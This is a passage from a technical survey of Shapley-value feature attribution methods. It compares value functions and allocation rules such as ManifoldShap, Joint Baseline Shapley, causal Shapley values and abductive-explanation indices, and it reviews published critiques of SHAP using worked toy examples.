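A method that assigns zero credit to unused features could not have found an effect of race on these predictions, and most of the alternatives would have needed access to the formula. But the attributions measure what knowing a defendant's race indicates about the score, not how the score would change if the defendant's race were different. COMPAS also used information that is missing from the data. Mase and colleagues warn that accounting for a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and they draw no conclusion about whether the tool is fair.

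## Value functions designed to stay within possible inputs

Researchers have looked for a compromise between the marginal and conditional value functions. As the example of the two equal coins showed, no efficient method can always assign zero to features that a model ignores and also give the same explanation for models that agree on all possible inputs.

Mase and colleagues' two columns about children make a convenient test. Let C be 1 if a person has children and M be 1 if the first child is male, so (C, M) = (0, 1) is impossible. Suppose half of all people have children and half of first children are boys. Model A returns M and ignores C, while model B returns C × M. They differ only at the impossible input (0, 1), where A returns 1 and B returns 0. The input to be explained is (1, 1), for which both models predict 1, compared with an average prediction of 1/4.

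### Discarding the impossible hybrids

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, fill in absent features as the marginal value function does, but keep only the hybrids that fall inside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) | (x_S, X_{N∖S}) ∈ Z ]

This is the simplest form of their method, ManifoldShap. A more general form also takes account of causal relations among the features.

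In the pay example, let Z contain everyone whose experience is at most their age minus 16. A 20-year-old can then have at most four years of experience, so only the 25-year-old's three years can replace the missing value. Age alone is worth $12 under both pay models. Experience alone is worth $18, because all four of its hybrids are possible. The attributions are −8.5 for age and −2.5 for experience under both models.

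If the 25-year-old were not in the background data, no permitted hybrid would remain for age alone, and the worth of that coalition would be undefined. This problem does not arise with the true distribution when the features take finitely many values, because that distribution includes people who match the explained input exactly, but a sample may not include any of them.

In the children example, ManifoldShap gives C zero and M 3/4 under both models. The worth of M alone is 1, since the analyst discards the childless hybrids. The worth of C alone is 1/4, because the values of M come from the whole population, and only a quarter of people have a first-born son. These hybrids are all possible, but three-quarters of them are parents whose first child is a daughter, so the remaining inputs can still occur at unrealistic rates after the impossible ones are excluded.

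#### Which axioms survive

The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction inside Z, and additivity still holds. Symmetry between two features requires that the model, the data density and Z all treat them alike.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature gets zero if Z is a box, meaning that each feature's permitted values do not depend on the others, and if that feature's values are always within its permitted range. For the proof to cover every feature, the box has to contain all the data. Every hybrid is then inside the box too, so the restriction changes nothing. With the two equal coins, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is not a box, and the ignored coin gets 1/4, as it does with the conditional value function.

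They defend this by comparing f with a model that equals f inside Z and returns 0 elsewhere. The two models are indistinguishable on Z, but the second may depend on a feature that f ignores, so they consider it misleading to give that feature an automatic zero.

Mase and colleagues' toy model x₁ − 2x₂ shows how the method can fall between the other two. For the input (0, 0, 0), with (1, 1, 0) impossible, the attributions are:

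| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap | −0.44 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Conditional | −0.55 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Taufiq and colleagues also consider all value functions that average the model over some distribution and are unaffected by changes outside Z. They prove that none of these uses a distribution closer to the interventional one than theirs does. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Other choices are equally close, such as replacing each discarded hybrid with the explained input itself. In the toy example, this would raise feature 3's attribution from 0.03 to 0.05.

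#### Drawing the boundary

Taufiq and colleagues describe three ways to choose Z. An analyst can include every input whose density exceeds a threshold, take the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, or train a classifier to distinguish real rows from altered ones. All three find inputs that are common or look realistic, which are not quite the same as possible inputs. The method also requires the explained input to lie in Z, so if Z holds 99.9 percent of the data, one person in 1,000 gets no explanation.

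Estimating the density is hard with many features. The mean squared error of a standard smoothing method shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) for n rows and d features. A hundred times more data would cut the error about fortyfold with one feature, but only about twofold with 20. For larger problems, one suggestion is to use a neural network that learns to generate the data.

In one experiment, the model returned its first feature and ignored the second, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the first. The set Z contained 99.9 percent of the data. Across 500 inputs, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature above the used one in 4 percent of cases. The conditional value function did so in over 30 percent of cases, and the marginal value function in none.

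The result depends on the size of Z. In another test, the second feature closely followed a sine curve of the first, and the model again returned the first feature. When Z covered everything, ManifoldShap was identical to the marginal value function. With 90 or 85 percent of the data in Z, the unused feature's attributions were still closer to zero than the conditional ones, but at 80 percent they no longer centred on zero. The compromise also weakens when features are strongly dependent, which is when marginal hybrids are least realistic. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap gave the unused feature about as much credit as the conditional value function did.

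The method reliably provides stability. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, the worth of each feature subset also differs by at most δ between them. When Taufiq and colleagues changed models only outside Z, the marginal attributions changed much more than those from ManifoldShap. The conditional value function has no such guarantee when Z leaves out some rare but possible inputs, because it still averages over them.

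### Multiplying by the density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start from axioms for the value function itself. Shapley's axioms say how to divide a game once its worths are known, whereas these say how a model f, a data density p and a fixed baseline x′ should produce the worths. The main ones are:

- Linearity: the worth is linear in the model and also in the density.
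- Dummy: if neither the model nor the density depends on a feature, adding it leaves the worth unchanged.
- Null: the worth of the empty coalition depends only on f(x′) and p(x′).
- Set relevance: the worth of S depends only on how f and p behave on inputs that match x on S.

They add symmetry, a version of efficiency, and robustness to changes in the model where the density is low. They prove that only one value function satisfies all the axioms:

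v(S) = f(x_S, x′_{N∖S}) · p(x_S, x′_{N∖S})

The resulting attributions are called Joint Baseline Shapley. The axioms make the formula unique. By set relevance, the worth of S does not change when the features in S are fixed at their values from x. Neither f nor p then depends on those features, so by the dummy axiom the worth of S equals the worth of the empty coalition. By the null axiom, that worth depends only on f and p at a single input, the hybrid. Because the worth is linear in each of these two numbers, it is a constant times their product, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

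Much therefore depends on the axiom of linearity in the density, which implies that an input twice as common counts twice as much. This is hard to justify if the aim is to explain a prediction. A rule that counted every possible input fully and every impossible input as zero would violate the axiom.

#### What the zero does

An impossible hybrid has density 0, so its worth is 0 whatever the model returns. Models that agree on all possible inputs therefore get the same attributions. But 0 is itself a possible worth, so assigning it to a missing coalition is no more neutral here than in Dubey's examples.

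Take the 20-year-old with one year of experience again, with the 45-year-old who has 20 years as the baseline. For simplicity, suppose the possible inputs involved are equally likely, and leave out their common density. The only impossible hybrid is the 20-year-old with 20 years of experience:

| Model output | Worth of neither | Age alone | Experience alone | Both | Attribution to age | Attribution to experience |
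|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 30 | 0 | 20 | 12 | −19 | +1 |
| Hourly pay minus $30 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −18 | −4 | −14 |

In the first row, the formula treats the impossible worker as someone paid nothing, so having only one year of experience appears to raise pay. Subtracting $30 from every prediction loses no information about pay, but it makes experience the main reason for the low prediction. Without the density factor, the subtraction would cancel out of every marginal contribution.

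Efficiency also changes, because the attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) rather than the difference between the predictions. If the 20-year-old were three times as common as the baseline worker, the total would be 3 × 12 − 30 = +6 in units of the baseline density, even though the predicted pay is $18 lower. A model that returns 1 for everyone can also get nonzero attributions. In the children example, with a childless person as the baseline, M's attribution would be −1/4.

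A feature the model doesn't use can also get credit if the density depends on it. Taufiq and colleagues give an extreme case with two independent standard normal features and the model exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output. The product of the two depends only on x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit and x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets none. No input is impossible in this example. They confirmed the result on 500 inputs, using a version that averages over many baselines.

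Yeh and colleagues tested their method on photographs from 50 categories. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from 50 images and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area means a faster fall:

| Quantity measured | Joint Baseline | Fixed baseline without density | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output × density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Model output | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

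The method did best on the product it was designed to explain. For the model's output alone, the ordinary fixed baseline was better.

Their calculations also depart from the exact formula. For the images, they assigned zero worth to every coalition with fewer than 80 percent of the pixels, because the density of such coalitions is usually tiny. In a test on census data, they estimated the density with a classifier whose output they kept between 0.01 and 0.99, so no input had an estimated density of exactly zero. In that test, changing the model only in low-density regions barely affected their attribution to sex but reduced the conditional attribution by more than half.

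### Letting a change spread to its effects

Janzing and colleagues applied Pearl's do(…) to the numbers fed into a model. Causal value functions apply it to the features of the real person:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

With do-Shapley values, setting a feature changes whatever it causes, but not its own causes. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate this with salaries. Education affects seniority, so fixing someone's education should change their expected seniority but not their age. The conditional value function would change their expected age too.

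When the worth uses the real outcome Y instead of the model's output, the result is usually called the do-Shapley value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) traces it to Yonghan Jung and colleagues in 2022 and treats "causal Shapley value", a term from 2020, as another name for it. Others use "causal Shapley value" only for explanations of a model. The difference between explaining the outcome and explaining a model matters when features are effects of the outcome. Setting a patient's fever does not change whether they have an infection, so fever gets a do-Shapley value of zero for the infection, even though a model's prediction can still respond to fever. *cc-Shapley* found that causal Shapley values of a model can give a misleading negative attribution to a suppressor, a feature that is useful only because it helps interpret another.

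Shapley's axioms hold for these worths as for any others. Parafita and colleagues also prove that a feature gets zero credit if no causal path leads from it to the output being explained. A feature the model ignores can still get credit if it influences one that the model uses.

#### The childless person with a son

In the children example, the arrow runs from C to M. Setting C to 1 produces only possible inputs, because the analyst then draws M as it occurs among parents. Setting M to 1 does not change the distribution of C, so half of the resulting inputs describe childless people with a son. Model A returns 1 for all the resulting inputs, but model B returns 1 only for the parents. The attributions to C and M are 1/8 and 5/8 for model A, and 3/8 each for model B.

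No real-world intervention could produce this combination, since nobody can give a childless person a first-born son without giving them a child. Parafita and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every combination of values has positive probability. They also assume that the causal graph is known and that the data are enough to determine the effect of each intervention. These assumptions rule out cases in which some inputs are impossible. An analyst can still run the model on impossible inputs, but could not learn from any data what the real outcome would be.

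Their experiments deal with the amount of computation required. If A affects B and only B affects the outcome directly, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so {A, B} and {B} have the same worth. Their algorithm finds such duplicates. On random graphs with up to 20 features and a tenth of the possible arrows, it left about a tenth of the coalitions to evaluate for the larger graphs. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, it cut the time from 26 minutes to 21. The algorithm saves nothing if every feature affects the output directly.

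#### Intervening on arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that setting a whole feature mixes its own influence with what it inherited from its causes. They make the arrows of the causal graph the players, including the arrows from features into the model. Fixing an arrow passes the explained value of its starting feature along that arrow only. An arrow's share is its average marginal contribution over the permitted orders,

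Ψ(e) = average over orders of [ v(P ∪ {e}) − v(P) ],

where P contains the arrows before e, and arrows into a feature must precede those out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum over its outgoing arrows.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus an independent uniform amount, and the output is the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2) and a reference output of 0, interventions on whole features give X₁ 3/4 and X₂ 5/4, while interventions on arrows give them 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues prefer the second answer because part of X₂'s value comes from X₁. But requiring X₁ to enter first would give the same answer, so this example does not show that arrows are needed.

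They state four requirements. Credit must follow causal effects, credit must add up to the gap from the baseline, a cause must be able to gain from cooperating with its effects, and each feature must be credited only with influence it did not inherit. Of the eight methods they compare, only theirs meets all four. This result is weaker than a uniqueness theorem, which would exclude every other possible rule.

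Impossible combinations also occur here. Fixing only the arrow from C to M gives M the distribution it has among parents, while the model still receives values of C drawn from the whole population. A quarter of the resulting inputs describe a childless person with a son. The attributions to C and M are 1/4 and 1/2 for model A, and 1/3 and 5/12 for model B.

On simulated data with four features, Sun and colleagues' algorithm had an average error of 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal attributions, 31.02 for conditional ones and 58.75 for interventions on whole features. They measured these errors against a benchmark that split each cause into separate copies, one for each arrow. Because they built the benchmark on the assumption that credit belongs to arrows, the test mainly confirms that the algorithm calculates what they intended.

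### Ignored features and agreeing models

The children example puts the value functions side by side. Each cell gives the attributions to C and M, and Joint Baseline Shapley uses a childless person as its baseline:

| Value function | Model A, which ignores C | Model B, which uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/8, 5/8 | 1/8, 5/8 |
| ManifoldShap | 0, 3/4 | 0, 3/4 |
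| Joint Baseline | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| Causal, whole features | 1/8, 5/8 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| Causal, arrows | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/3, 5/12 |

ManifoldShap gives the same explanation to models that agree on all possible inputs, provided that Z contains no impossible inputs. It also gives the ignored feature zero attribution here, but it cannot always do so, as in the two-coin example. Joint Baseline Shapley also gives the same explanation to models that agree on all possible inputs if the estimated density is exactly zero at every impossible input. However, it does not guarantee zero attribution for ignored features, and its attributions no longer add up to a difference between predictions.

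Both causal methods fail both tests in this example. They deliberately give C credit under model A, because having children affects M, which the model uses. The difference between models A and B has no such justification, because it comes entirely from predictions about childless people with sons. A causal graph can show which features influence others, but an analyst who sets an effect without its cause still needs a separate rule to exclude the impossible results.

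## Allocation rules that do not use every coalition

All the value functions so far assign a worth to every coalition, because the Shapley formula requires one. An analyst could instead choose an allocation rule that uses fewer worths. The main argument for the Shapley value was its uniqueness theorem, so where the theorem doesn't apply, another rule may be equally well justified.

### Minimal sets that guarantee a prediction

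Some explanations use only a few coalitions. A set of features S is sufficient for the model's prediction at an input x if the model returns that prediction for every input that matches x on S. S is minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* gives the example of a lending model that approves anyone who meets one of four conditions:

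- under 20 and borrowing for education
- over 30, borrowing for real estate, and with a credit score above 700
- a credit score above 700 and more than $300,000 in the bank
- over 25 and more than $1 million in the bank

A 22-year-old with a credit score of 0 and $50,000 in the bank applies for a real estate loan, and the model rejects the application. Age rules out every condition except the third, and the credit score rules out the third, so {age, credit} is sufficient for the rejection. The other minimal sufficient sets are {age, bank} and {purpose, bank, credit}.

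A list like this can be long, and it doesn't rank the features. We also cannot compute Shapley values from it without further information. Each marginal contribution compares a coalition with and without one feature, and because no minimal set contains another, at least one of the two coalitions is not on the list. One such coalition is {credit}. From the list we know only that the credit score alone does not guarantee a refusal. Its effect on the average prediction depends on what the model predicts for other applicants.

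Three indices need only the list. Two come from the study of voting power, and the responsibility index comes from work on causation:

- Holler-Packel: the number of minimal sets that contain the feature
- Deegan-Packel: the sum of 1/|S| over the minimal sets S that contain the feature
- Responsibility: 1/|S| for the smallest minimal set S that contains the feature

For the refused applicant, they give:

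| Index | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each index has its own uniqueness theorem. All three satisfy symmetry and give 0 to a feature that is in no minimal set. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy minimal monotonicity, meaning that a feature's score cannot fall if it keeps all its minimal sets and perhaps gains others. The axioms for these two differ only in the total the scores must add up to, which is the number of minimal sets (here 3) for Deegan-Packel and the number of memberships in those sets (here 7) for Holler-Packel. It is hard to justify the Holler-Packel total except by the fact that the index produces it.

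The axioms for the responsibility index concern the size of a feature's smallest minimal set. A feature with a smaller such set cannot score lower than one with a larger set, and a feature whose only minimal set contains just that feature scores 1. If several features are merged, the merged feature's score cannot exceed the sum of their separate scores, and it must equal that sum when those features form the smallest minimal set for each of them.

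Minimal monotonicity is incompatible with a fixed total of 1. If {1, 2} is the only minimal set, symmetry gives features 1 and 2 half each. If {3, 4} is also a minimal set, features 1 and 2 must keep their halves, and features 3 and 4 get half each by the same reasoning, so the total is 2.

The indices did better than SHAP on models built to deceive explanation methods. These models predict from race alone when an input looks real and from two made-up features otherwise, so the hybrid inputs that SHAP uses hide the role of race. On data about defendants scored by COMPAS, SHAP ranked race first in 42 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for the responsibility index and 87 percent for the other two indices. However, the responsibility index produces many ties, and it also ranked each made-up feature first in about 61 percent of cases.

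### The Weber and Harsanyi sets

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that Shapley's axioms do little to justify his value as a method of explanation, because no division rule can correct a badly chosen value function. They consider efficiency the essential axiom because it connects the attributions to the quantity being explained. Their procedure has three steps:

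1. Choose a quantity to explain, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's output.
2. Choose a value function for which v(N) equals that quantity.
3. Choose an efficient division rule that makes the result easy to interpret.

For the last step they suggest two families of rules. A rule in the Weber set averages marginal contributions over some probability distribution p on the orders of arrival:

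φᵢ(v) = Σ over all orders π of p(π) · [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

As before, P contains the players who come before i. A rule in the Harsanyi set divides each coalition's dividend among its members:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over all T containing i of λᵢ(T) · d(T)

The weights λᵢ(T) cannot be negative, and they add up to 1 within each coalition T. The Shapley value belongs to both families, with equally likely orders in the first formula and equal weights 1/|T| in the second.

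Every rule in the Weber set is also in the Harsanyi set, since using a single order gives each coalition's dividend to the member who arrives last. But some rules in the Harsanyi set are not in the Weber set. One example is a rule that gives the dividend of {1, 2} to player 1, that of {2, 3} to player 2 and that of {1, 3} to player 3. Player 1 would have to arrive after 2, 2 after 3, and 3 after 1, which is impossible.

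Both families give null players 0, which rules out giving everything to feature 1, as efficiency alone would permit. Both also satisfy additivity if the weights do not depend on the worths. An analyst who replaces the Shapley value with another such rule therefore gives up little besides symmetry. A rule in the Weber set avoids missing coalitions only if it gives probability 0 to every order that passes through one, as with precedence constraints.

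Il Idrissi and colleagues compare allocation rules using the model X₁ + X₂ and an unused feature X₃, whose correlation with X₁ is ρ. The features are normally distributed with variance 1, and a coalition's worth is the share of the output's variance that it explains. The Shapley value gives X₃ a share of ρ²/4, or about 0.20 when ρ = 0.9. An alternative rule, proportional marginal effects, gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

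For features 1 and 3, this rule divides their joint worth in proportion to what each adds when it enters last. Feature 3 adds nothing once feature 1 is known, so it gets nothing. But if feature 3 were an exact copy of feature 1, neither would add anything when it entered last, and the proportion would be 0 to 0. The rule therefore cannot show which of the two equal coins a model uses. It also violates additivity.

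The choice of value function matters more to them. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, they prefer a recent value function that attributes x₁ + x₁x₂/2 to feature 1. They find the conditional attribution less faithful to the formula because it has an extra term that depends on ρ. The marginal attribution differs from their preferred one only by the constant ρ/2.

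### Using only the smallest and largest coalitions

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose a rule that needs only 2n + 2 worths. These are the worths of the empty coalition, each single feature, each coalition that lacks one feature, and the full coalition. With 20 features, that is 42 worths instead of 1,048,576. Each feature first gets the average of what it adds when it enters first and when it enters last:

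bᵢ = ½ · [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + ½ · [ v(N) − v(N∖{i}) ]

These scores usually do not add up to v(N) − v(∅). The rule divides the gap equally among the features that change the worth in at least one of the two positions, and gives the others 0.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, for any number of features except three, this rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms, including efficiency, the null player axiom and a limit on the information used. With three features, 2n + 2 equals 8, so the rule uses every coalition, and the Shapley value also satisfies the axioms.

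The rule matches the Shapley value whenever all coalitions of three or more features have dividends of 0. Otherwise, it can shift credit between features that do not interact. Suppose a model returns 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, plus another 1 if feature 4 is present. Feature 4 always adds exactly 1, but the rule gives it 7/8 and gives the other three 3/8 each instead of 1/3. If a model instead returns 1 whenever at least two of its four features are present, no feature adds anything when it enters first or last, and the rule is undefined.

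On tabular data, the attributions were close to exact Shapley values, which supports using the rule as a fast approximation. But the rule selects coalitions by size, not admissibility, so it still needs a worth for the "green" column alone and for all columns except "green". Hiraki and colleagues use the marginal value function, so the model still runs on hybrid inputs.

### Objections to the Shapley value itself

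Other critics doubt that the Shapley value answers the questions people ask, even when every coalition has a worth. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) objects to additivity because the sum of two games has little meaning by itself. Without that axiom, a rule could give equal shares to all features that are not null players. This would be uninformative for a linear model because large and small effects would get the same credit.

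They argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and have mean 0, every coalition except N has a worth of 0, so all features get equal credit whatever their values. For three features with the values 1, 1 and 10, each gets 10/3. This equal split does not show which value was unusually large, though a defender could reply that all three features are equally necessary, because replacing any one of them with its average would reduce the product to 0.

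Attributions can also be a poor guide to action. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's attribution is also 2. This person might take the positive attribution as a reason to raise x further, but 2 is the model's maximum output, so any change in x would lower it.

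Another of their objections concerns necessary causes. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that the temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary, while neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with dividing the credit among all three. But if a long-winged beetle with both mutations is compared with a beetle that has none of the three causes, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, as in the glove market. This ranking agrees with Lipton, although the mutations still get some credit.

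#### Choosing features for a model

*Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), by Fryer and colleagues, uses toy games to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against feature selection. Suppose features 1 and 2 are duplicates that raise a model's accuracy by 6 points, whether it uses one or both, and feature 3 always adds another 2 points. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2, so keeping the two highest-ranked features selects both duplicates and gains 6 points, while keeping features 1 and 3 would gain 8. This happens because symmetry requires the duplicates to share their credit equally, even though the second adds nothing once the model has the first.

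*Feature Importance* (2023), by Verdinelli and Wasserman, questions why axioms for the importance of a feature should refer to every submodel. A simpler measure, LOCO, compares the full model only with models that leave out one feature. In the example above, LOCO gives 0, 0 and 2, so selecting features by their LOCO scores would discard both duplicates. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that correlation between features distorts both LOCO and the Shapley value. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features, which undermines the use of Shapley values in scientific discovery. To choose a subset of features, it makes more sense to compare the worths of whole subsets than to rank features by any single score.

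### Keeping the Shapley value and changing the worths

Marques-Silva and his colleagues call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it is in no minimal sufficient set, and they look for irrelevant features that get more credit than relevant ones. They now attribute misleading scores to the value function, not to the Shapley value.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two binary features and four equally likely inputs. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The explained input is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ guarantees the prediction, so {1} is the only minimal set of features that does so. The worths are 3/4 for the empty coalition, 1 for {1}, 5/4 for {2} and 1 for both. Feature 1 adds 1/4 when it enters first and subtracts 1/4 when it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0, while the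 irrelevant feature 2 gets 1/4.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that models with misleading Shapley scores exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. The proof constructs such models but does not show how common they are among trained models.

One could object that the Shapley value and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that the scores would mislead people under any proposed meaning, and cites an earlier promise that a feature with no influence gets 0. Here, though, feature 2 influences the model when x₁ = 0, so it is not a null player and the axiom holds. The score of 0 for feature 1 is still seriously misleading for someone who wants to change the prediction, because only changing feature 1 can do that.

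Marques-Silva and his colleagues therefore use a value function that sets v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and v(S) = 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this value function, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and no score is negative.

The list of minimal sets now determines every worth, because a coalition is sufficient exactly when it contains one of them. The Shapley value can therefore turn the list into feature scores. For the refused loan applicant, it gives 5/12 to age, 1/4 each to bank balance and credit score, and 1/12 to purpose. These scores add up to 1, so the Shapley value must violate minimal monotonicity. For example, if {3, 4} joins {1, 2} as a minimal set, the scores of features 1 and 2 fall from 1/2 to 1/4.

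The repaired scores always add up to 1, so they no longer account for the gap between the prediction and the average, and they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. A coalition that preserves the prediction for all but one input in a million gets the same worth as the empty coalition. For numerical predictions, the analyst also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. In the two-feature example, treating 3/2 as close enough to 1 would make feature 2 sufficient by itself, and each feature would get 1/2.

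The new scores are also harder to compute exactly. For one class of Boolean circuits, an efficient algorithm computes the ordinary scores, but computing the new ones is NP-hard. Létoffé and colleagues suggest a variant that takes less computation. It replaces the model with a function that returns 1 if the prediction is the same as for x and 0 otherwise, then runs SHAP on that function. On 112 inputs to six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a score with a larger absolute value than a relevant one in 43 cases, and the variant did so in none.

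The variant does not guarantee this result, as one can check with a decision tree from a talk by Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. If x₁ = 1, the tree returns x₃. Otherwise it returns 1 if x₂ or x₄ is 1, and 0 if neither is. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1) the prediction is 1, and the minimal sets are {1, 4} and {3, 4}. The cheaper variant changes nothing here, because the tree already returns 1 for the same prediction and 0 for a different one. If all inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are:

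| Worth of a coalition | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction (ordinary SHAP and the cheaper variant) | 1/24 | −1/12 | 1/8 | 7/24 |
| 1 if sufficient, 0 otherwise | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

With average predictions as worths, the irrelevant feature 2 gets a score twice the size of feature 1's. With sufficiency, it gets 0.

An analyst who switches to sufficiency must still decide whether to consider impossible inputs. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues require a sufficient set to guarantee the prediction for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. For the two equal coins and the model f = x₁, {1} is then the only minimal sufficient set, and the scores are 1 and 0. If the guarantee has to hold only for possible inputs, either coin is sufficient by itself, and each gets 1/2. The first pair of scores is twice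 the marginal attributions for the same model, and the second pair is twice the conditional attributions.
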